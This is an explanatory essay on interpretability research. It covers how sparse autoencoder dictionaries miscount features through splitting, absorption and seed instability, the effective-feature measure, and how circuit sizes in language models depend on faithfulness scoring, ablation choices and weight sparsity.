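Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for Base64 text in their dictionary of 512 latents. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for Base64 that encodes ordinary text. Their dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

These distinctions are real. The tokeniser usually joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit is rarely followed by another digit token, and the latent for digits makes the model less likely to predict one. However, the network was the same in all three cases, so whether it has one Base64 feature or three depends on how fine the distinctions are meant to be.

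Splitting can quickly multiply the count. Another of their dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If a layer represents 100 words and 100 contexts separately, it has 200 features, but a dictionary with one latent for each word in each context would have 10,000 latents.

The sparsity penalty encourages latents that represent combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

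To see why, suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Rebuilding a blue square from two latents takes an activation of 1 from each, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" latent, whose direction also has length 1, would have an activation of √2 (about 1.41). It reconstructs the input equally well, but the penalty is 29% lower and L0 falls from 2 to 1. Training therefore favours nine latents over six if the dictionary has room, even though the network represents only six properties.

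Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein split into parts including scientists, Germany and famous people. The parts resembled latents in smaller dictionaries, which is good evidence that wider dictionaries combine what narrower ones keep separate. This does not show that the parts are basic, because the researchers also had to choose a width and sparsity setting for the second autoencoder.

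### Absorption

In absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example based on work by Chanin and colleagues. If a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", the L latent may fail to fire on "lion".

The cause is again the sparsity penalty. If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the direction for starting with L, one active latent can represent both properties instead of two. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words that start with L, 100 of which are "lion". The general latent for starting with L then fires on only the other 900. Someone who reads it as a detector for L will underestimate how often the network represents that property, and ablating it won't remove the information from any instance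 of "lion".

In absorption, unlike splitting, the general latent survives but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. The dictionary can have the right number of latents, one for L and one for "lion", and still be wrong about when the network represents each property, so counting latents would not reveal the error.

It is unclear how common this is. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their dictionaries for MLPs, but they caution that the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

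### Dead latents and missing information

Of the 4,096 latents in the main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied, 168 were dead, meaning they fired on none of 100 million examples. Another 292 fired less than once in a million examples and behaved oddly in other ways. Leaving out both groups reduces the count by 11%, to 3,636.

As with dead neurons, the count depends on how much text researchers use, but it also depends on how they train the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match examples the autoencoder reconstructed badly, while Gerasimov and colleagues gave dead latents an extra training signal. Both methods raise the number of live latents without changing the network being studied.

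A count of latents also leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. To measure how much this matters, researchers run the network with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones and calculate

loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with the layer zeroed − normal loss).

If the loss is normally 3.00, rises to 4.00 when the MLP is zeroed, and rises only to 3.21 with the rebuilt activations, the dictionary recovers 0.79 of the 1.00 increase, or 79%. Bricken and colleagues report this figure for their dictionary of 4,096 latents. No latent captures the other 21% of the MLP's contribution, so the count leaves it out. Their widest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. The researchers expect each further gain to take more latents than the last.

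The missing part could consist of features that the dictionary represents imprecisely or features that it lacks. Leask and colleagues distinguished these by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary already represents "blue" correctly with an activation of 1, adding another "blue" latent with the same activation gives a total of 2, which is as far from the correct value as 0. The reconstruction therefore gets worse if the new latent duplicates existing ones, but should improve if it adds something new.

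One study trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. At each of the four doublings from 768 to 12,288 latents, the larger dictionary included latents that were new relative to the smaller one.

These experiments are relevant to what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, which would be unique, complete and indivisible. A wider dictionary is more complete, but it also has more latents like "Einstein" that can be divided, so there may be no single width that gives both completeness and indivisibility. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for a given task.

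### Different latents from different seeds

Uniqueness fails even when researchers keep the width the same. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is the overlap between directions after rescaling them to length 1.)

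Only 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in no other. That is about 11,500 latents per dictionary, or more than 100,000 across all nine. Pooling the dictionaries therefore gives a total number of distinct latents several times as large as any one dictionary, and the total keeps rising with each new seed.

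Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, even though the other training run did not find them. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules were different. About 52% of latents were stable (matched in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and 10% were unstable (matched in at most 5%).

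The number of stable latents also depends partly on the method. These TopK dictionaries, with 64 active latents per token, have about 8,600 stable latents out of 16,384. An older type of autoencoder, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, had about 13,300 at the same width and nearly the same L0, but it explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

Unstable latents matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for their lower activity, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Training for longer made latents more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

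Some of the instability may come from different ways of dividing up the same space. For example, a dictionary could have three latents in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If another seed gives the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees, each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbour in the first dictionary. All three latents would count as different, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

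Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the unstable latents from one seed lay mostly in a region that could also account for the unstable latents from another. In an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, the 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. Such confinement is a plausible cause of instability in real models, although the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

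### Dictionaries for random transformers

If a dictionary reveals what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should give a noticeably different result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared dictionaries for the residual streams of the trained models with dictionaries for four altered versions:

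- The first replaced all the weights with random numbers, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix.
- The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings.
- The third was the original model before any training.
- The fourth was a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that even the same word had no consistent representation.

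Every dictionary had 64 latents for each coordinate of the residual stream, with 32 active per token (the L0). Both numbers were the same by design for trained and random models, so neither could show whether a model had learned anything.

The researchers then tested whether the latents had clear meanings. For 100 latents from each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation based on text that activated the latent, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other excerpts activated the latent too. In the largest model, the AUROC for the trained version overlapped with the scores for the random versions, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the random versions did worse, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that they could tell trained from random weights in their one-layer transformer.

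Measures of reconstruction also failed to separate trained and random models reliably. The two often scored much closer to each other than to the control on the share of variance explained and on the similarity between original and reconstructed activations. Loss recovered did not separate them either, because a random transformer predicts text very badly whether or not its activations are replaced.

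These aggregate scores could not distinguish a latent for a single word from one for an abstract idea. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way.

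A latent that fires only on the word "file" is easy to explain, so a dictionary of such latents can get a high score. Random models can produce such latents because text is already sparse. Each word appears in only a small share of positions, and random layers may preserve enough of the differences between word embeddings for an autoencoder to recover them. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers increase this sparsity, but their toy models don't settle which explanation is right.

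The experiment shows that clear meanings and good reconstruction, on average, are not enough to establish that a dictionary has found something the network learned, though it does not show that the latents of trained models are meaningless. Stability across seeds may be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

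### Counting effective features

A plain count also weights every latent equally, although networks use some far more than others. In dictionaries with about 4,000 to 128,000 latents, Zhang and Wang found that the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If all latents contributed equally, ten would account for at most 0.25%. The latents that contributed most also tended to be less interpretable and more redundant.

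In December 2025, Bereska and colleagues proposed a count that takes this into account. For each latent i, they add up its activations over a large sample and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is the entropy of the shares. Suppose three latents have total activations of 50, 25 and 25, so their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 × ln 4 = 1.04, and F is e^1.04, or 2.83. This is slightly less than 3 because the latents contribute unequally. The table shows how F changes with the shares:

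| Shares of total activation | Latents | Effective features |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 3 | 3.00 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 3 | 2.83 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3 | 1.12 |
| 49%, 1%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 2.97 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4.00 |

Dead latents add nothing to F, and rare ones add little. In the fourth row, the largest latent from the second row loses a small part of its activity to a new latent, and F barely changes. In the last row, that largest latent splits into two equal halves, and F rises by 41%. The effective count therefore reduces the problem of splitting but does not remove it.

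Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons, N, and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. This interpretation seems too strong, because F is 1.12 in the third row, but a layer would still need three dimensions to represent three independent properties without overlap. F is better understood as a measure of how many latents carry most of the activation. Bereska and colleagues themselves describe it as a proxy for complexity rather than a literal count.

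The measure was first checked on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Estimates of superposition from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether F would keep rising with dictionary width, as a plain count does. They used a smaller version of the odd-or-even task from the quantization experiments, with three subtasks of four bits each. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons and fitted dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, which the researchers attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the latents almost entirely.

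This is the best evidence that a count from a learned dictionary can reflect the network instead of the dictionary's width. But it comes from a very small network, and researchers still have to choose the penalty. The task limits how many meaningful features there could be, but does not determine how many the network uses. A flat curve therefore shows that F has stopped depending on width, but not that F is correct.

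In some networks, the count also predicted a limit on performance. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences, and found about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. They then compressed the networks' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. Performance held up until the number of dimensions fell to about the number of effective features, then got worse and eventually collapsed.

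Results for language models are much less precise. For one MLP of Pythia 70M, about 21,000 of the dictionary's 32,768 latents were active. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another.

### Superposition and adversarial attacks

Bereska and colleagues used their measure to test Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer. If features overlap, an attacker can exploit the interference with small changes that affect many features at once. If the suggestion is right, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition.

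Image classifiers were trained on attacks of increasing strength, and a dictionary was fitted to each layer, always with four times as many latents as the layer had units and a penalty of 0.1. The effect of the training depended on how hard the task was. The effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value when there were two classes, but fell by up to 60% when there were ten.

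Whether a network lost or gained features also depended on its size. The smallest single-layer networks, with eight hidden units, lost features on every task, while those with 512 hidden units gained features even when they had to distinguish ten classes. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while some late layers had four times as many as before.

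Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity has to drop features. They did not identify any of the added features, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. Some results also do not fully fit it. In some cases, moderate training against attacks raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it.

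Some networks became more robust as their effective count rose, so reducing superposition cannot be necessary for robustness. Superposition could still make other networks more vulnerable, or other changes during training could have a larger effect. Testing this would require changing the amount of superposition directly and measuring how easy the network is to attack.

### Why comparisons can work when totals do not

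To test this theory, researchers only needed to know whether the count rose or fell, and they can learn that from a dictionary even if its totals are wrong. Suppose network A really has 10 equally active features and network B has 20, and the dictionary splits each feature into three equal parts. The effective counts would be 30 and 60, which are both three times too high, but network B's count would still be twice network A's.

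Comparing the number of features in two networks fails if the dictionaries distort the counts differently. Suppose network A has 10 features and network B has 20. If each of A's features is split into three and B's are left whole, the counts are 30 and 20, and A wrongly appears to have more features. Researchers therefore need to use the same dictionary width, sparsity penalty, type of autoencoder, amount of training and kind of data for both networks. They should also train several dictionaries on each network with different seeds, to check that the difference between networks is larger than the difference between runs.

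The same dictionary settings can have different effects on different networks. If one network's activations are twice as large as another's, the squared error is four times as large but the sparsity penalty only doubles. A penalty of 0.1 on the larger activations then has the same effect as 0.05 on the smaller ones, and a weaker penalty can increase splitting. Rescaling both sets of activations to the same average size before training removes this difference. Repeating the comparison at several widths and penalties can reveal other differences caused by the settings, because a real difference between the networks should usually keep the same direction as the totals change.

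## How large a circuit is

A circuit's nodes can be either latents or neurons, so researchers can compare the two by finding which gives the smaller circuit for the same behaviour. The comparison is fair only if both circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers score a circuit by ablating parts of the model and measuring what remains. Let m be the average logit difference over a set of prompts. The scores use four values: m(M) for the intact model, m(C) with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M∖C) with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) with every node ablated. Then

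faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose that on sentences with plural subjects, "are" leads "is" by 4.0 in the intact model, by 3.3 when only the circuit is working, by 1.2 when only the circuit is ablated, and by 0.5 when every node is ablated. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. Both formulas subtract 0.5 because the nodes being counted did not produce that part of the lead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since removing a complete circuit removes all of the behaviour.

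Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. The two scores need not add up to 1. For example, both could be 0.8 if a second group of nodes could produce the same lead without the circuit.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out nodes that favour "is", its lead might be 4.7, giving a score of 1.2. Because m is an average, a circuit that leads by 6 on half the prompts and by 2 on the other half gets a perfect score of 1 if the model leads by 4 on every prompt.

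### One network, many sizes

To find a circuit, researchers often rank nodes by attribution and keep the top k. As k grows, faithfulness usually rises, so the result is a curve rather than a single size. Imagine that the nodes in the example contribute independently. The strongest four add 1.4, 0.7, 0.35 and 0.35 to the lead, and another 70 add 0.01 each, which makes up the full 3.5. The size of the circuit then depends on the faithfulness required:

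| Faithfulness required | Nodes needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 39 |
| 95% | 57 |
| 100% | 74 |

The number also depends on what counts as one node. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so neuron 12056 in layer 19 makes three nodes in their circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one each at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses one node for all token positions, but counts each read from or write to a residual stream coordinate as a separate node. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to another therefore makes three nodes and two edges.

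Counting edges instead of components can change which of two circuits is smaller. A component that reads from all 768 residual coordinates of GPT-2 small and writes to all 3,072 neurons of a layer has 3,840 edges, so ten such components have 38,400, while a hundred components with 40 edges each have 4,000. For this reason, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. They report that their circuits need fewer edges and fewer units than those of rival methods to reach the same scores. Because each method replaces part of the model with an approximation, they compare two circuits only if the approximations predict text almost equally well before pruning.

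A circuit's size doesn't include parts of the model that researchers did not treat as nodes. If only neurons are nodes, the attention heads keep working even when every node is ablated. If the heads alone produce 2.0 of a total lead of 4.0, a perfectly faithful circuit has to account for only the other 2.0.

### Latents against "neurons" in 2024

An influential early comparison strongly favoured latents. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and used the latents as nodes. They ranked the latents by estimating how much the model's choice of verb would change if each took its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. They then mean-ablated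 every node whose estimated effect was below a threshold.

Fewer than 100 nodes in the latent circuits explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 of what the paper calls neurons. Ablating a few of those nodes eliminated the behaviour, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

However, Marks and colleagues' latent circuits included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes, alongside the latents. An error node is a whole vector, with as many coordinates as the activation it came from, but it counts as only one node. The errors contained 1% to 15% of the variance. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The researchers acknowledged that error nodes cannot be fairly compared to neurons.

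*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, points out that including error nodes also favours bad autoencoders. The worse an autoencoder is, the more information ends up in its error. An autoencoder that reconstructs nothing would leave the whole activation in the error node, so a circuit made only of error nodes would be tiny and perfectly faithful but would explain nothing.

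The circuits that people read were also less faithful than the headline result suggests. Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for one case study to keep the work manageable, which gave a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. In this circuit, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and others promote the matching verb form. This account of how the model works is plausible, but it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

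An experiment that removed some of the latents gave better evidence that people had interpreted them correctly. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier largely learned gender. They then ablated the latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

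The comparison with neurons has a different problem, because the experiment did not test neurons in the sense used here. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. They applied their method to the same attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream as the autoencoders, so their 1,500 "neurons" were coordinates without a privileged basis.

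### The same task with real neurons

Arora and colleagues ran that test on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they chose nodes using 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and scored the circuit on 40 new pairs.

With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. The neuron circuits were smaller because the neurons' attribution scores were more unequal, with more extreme values, so a few high-scoring neurons made up more of the total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread more evenly through the model, whereas the highest-scoring output coordinates were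 concentrated in the last two layers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were again smaller by a factor of about 100.

Latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons at this stage. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, the attribution method that holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed. A gated MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two projections of the same input. Suppose that, with the nonlinearity fixed, the projections are 3x and 2x. The neuron's activation is then 6x², and its gradient is 12x. At x = 1, the activation is 6, but the gradient times the input is 12, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product so that the attributions add up to the right total.

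With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The whole model has 458,752 neurons, and the circuit may contain fewer than 200 distinct ones because of how the researchers count positions. They allowed the latent circuits to include error nodes, so if anything the comparison favoured latents.

The ranking held under some of the other choices. When Arora and colleagues calculated attributions without paired sentences, neurons still needed much smaller circuits than the other coordinates, and RelP still beat integrated gradients. The same was true when they tested those circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. RelP's advantage is less clear when the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. On a benchmark of five such tasks, its average error was 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's, while random selection scored 0.74.

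These results undermine the earlier conclusion that circuits made of neurons must be large. Much of the 2024 gap probably came from counting the wrong coordinates, and some of it from the attribution method. But Arora and colleagues did not retest Pythia 70M, so its neurons may really give larger circuits. Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, which Pythia lacks, and the researchers suggest gating may let a model represent more features while keeping its neurons sparse.

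The circuits were also more complex than one would expect from the number 200. Many neurons had automated descriptions relevant to verb agreement, including one that fires on plural nouns in several languages. Others had descriptions that seem unrelated to it, such as production processes in chemistry or the word "Times". Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 edges, or connections between neurons, to get above 80% faithfulness. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

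### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also looked for the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues had described using transcoder latents. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced a separate circuit for each. They included a neuron in a circuit if its attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits.

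The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Because they chose the 23 for their descriptions, coherent groups are weak evidence that the model works this way.

The interventions are more convincing. The researchers multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "states", this could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

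On most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The circuit could therefore have 257 neurons if we count those with a large enough estimated effect on this question, 23 if we count those a person could build an explanation from, or one if we want a good place to intervene.

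### Fewer than 20 latents in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports a circuit with fewer than 20 latents, no error nodes and a faithfulness of 95%, in a model more than 100 times the size of Pythia 70M. The circuit is small largely because of two changes to the method.

The autoencoders were at only four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. Everything between those points was left intact and did not count toward the circuit's size. The circuit therefore shows what information later layers need, but not how or where the model computes it.

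The researchers also replaced attribution with a learned mask. Each latent gets a switch, and training adjusts all the switches together so that the circuit's logit difference matches the model's with as few latents as possible. This can work better than scoring latents separately, which may give low scores to latents that can replace each other. On every task they tried, masks gave smaller circuits than integrated gradients at the same faithfulness.

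Circuit size depended heavily on how well the task suited the method. In one standard task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A name has to get from the beginning to the end, so it needs a latent at all four points, even if it doesn't change in between. This made the circuit large, although other researchers have explained the same behaviour with fairly few attention heads.

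The most useful result came from a task with Python dictionaries, which needed more latents than the other tasks. The model is given a dictionary of names and ages, then a request for one person's age. If the name is missing, Python gives an error that begins with "Traceback". The circuit relied on latents that detect repeated tokens. The model predicted an age if the requested name had appeared before, and an error otherwise. But these latents respond to any repeated token, even one that isn't a key in the dictionary.

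The researchers predicted that the model would fail if the name appeared in the wrong place. They swapped keys and values, so that the dictionary listed 18: "Ethan" instead of "Ethan": 18, and then asked for "Ethan", which should produce an error. The full model gave "Traceback" a probability of only 8% and gave 66% to "1", the first digit of 18. This is good evidence that the researchers had identified something the model relies on. They thought of the test because they knew what the latents respond to, which a count of latents would not have shown them.

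### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to have small circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who are unconnected with the H-Neurons paper, did this in November 2025 by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

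The models learned to write Python code, and were tested on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the correct answer. They fixed every other node at its mean over the training data.

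At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects that a token opens a string, and another indicates the kind of quotation mark. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

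A slightly more complicated circuit, for closing lists, has to determine whether the model is inside one pair of square brackets or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough. If the cutoff is 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly detects a nested list. Among 40 tokens, they give only 0.05, which led to the prediction that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on long lists, and so did similarly capable dense models.

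This is strong evidence for the explanation because the failure occurred in unpruned models. Still, the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also removed some leftover nodes manually, and in the bracket circuit they rescaled two activations to compensate for removing parts they judged redundant.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as equally capable dense models, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

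A small circuit in a sparse model does not show that a dense model has one. To connect the two kinds of model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, come from very small models, and concern single nodes rather than whole circuits.

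### Circuits that the model does not use

A mask can also produce a circuit that does the task differently from the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post by a researcher on the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the OpenAI experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested they were not faithful to the models.

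One test used a nonsense task. The model should normally complete "when rita went to the woods," with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". The researcher instead looked for a circuit that would output "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, which the model had no reason to learn. Using the mask, the researcher found one with about 30 nodes and an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary task took about ten nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to find, but a 30-node circuit is still very small for a behaviour the model does not have.

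This is possible because choosing nodes is itself a form of training. There are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, but only 2¹⁰ ways to assign one of two answers to each of the ten names in the task. Training a mask may therefore find nodes whose accidental effects add up to almost any simple rule.

Finding a working circuit is not enough to show that training put it there. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar masks achieved good performance on vision tasks in networks with random weights. By chance, some random units respond more to one kind of image than to another, and a mask can keep the ones that happen to push the output the right way. This does not show that no circuit is real. A commenter pointed out that searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw would not prove that real screws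 have no purpose.

The nonsense result depends partly on how one scores a circuit. The masks minimised loss on the task, without reference to what the full model does. Measuring faithfulness would have revealed the problem. If the full model favoured the nonsense answer by only 0.1, the fully ablated model by 0, and the circuit by 5, faithfulness would be 50, when it should be 1.

Other failures are harder to detect this way. In one test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The researcher trained the masks only on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name, which is not. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying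 mainly on the incorrect rule. Yet among 77 circuits that passed on the original sentences, many got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. The circuits came from the same model and settings, and only the mask's random starting point and the order of the data varied between training runs.

Pruning could also change the roles of individual nodes. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. In another case, an attention head attended back to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong on names and weak elsewhere. A person who read either circuit would misunderstand how the model works, even if every node in the circuit had a clear meaning.

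The circuits were small partly because the model rescales its activations. Suppose that before the last step, the full model's vector has a length of 10 and a component of 3 in favour of the correct answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the component 0.3. If pruning shrinks the vector to length 1 and the component to 0.3, the output is the same, although the circuit supplies only a tenth of the original signal. When the researcher kept the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the factors made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so it is not a complete solution.

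These findings do not refute the OpenAI results. The researcher mostly used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, and the models and tasks also differed. The OpenAI team also showed that ablating their circuits ruins the full model's performance, and they used their bracket circuit to correctly predict a failure in the full model. The post attributes the fault to the pruning method and leaves open whether training sparse models is worthwhile. But until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test, part of the 16-fold difference could reflect how easily pruning finds shortcuts in each kind of model.

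### How ablation changes the size

For the task of matching "he" and "she" to a name, the post gives a circuit size of about ten nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. One might expect the opposite, because a circuit can leave out a node that only supplies a constant under mean ablation but may have to include it under zero ablation. One commenter reports that zero ablation did generally give larger circuits in their own experiments. Nobody in the discussion explains the disagreement, and the researcher now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits.

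Resample ablation with paired prompts can make circuits look even better. In one of the OpenAI tasks, the model has to track whether a variable contains a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the test does not detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found that this method made good scores much easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits.

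Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, rather than with a single average, and requires that any two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. The OpenAI circuits do not fully pass this test. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is a tolerable substitute, because pushing a model into an unnatural state should harm its performance much more often than it helps. The nonsense circuit weakens this argument, at least for zero ablation, because a search over masks can find the rare cases where the disturbance helps.

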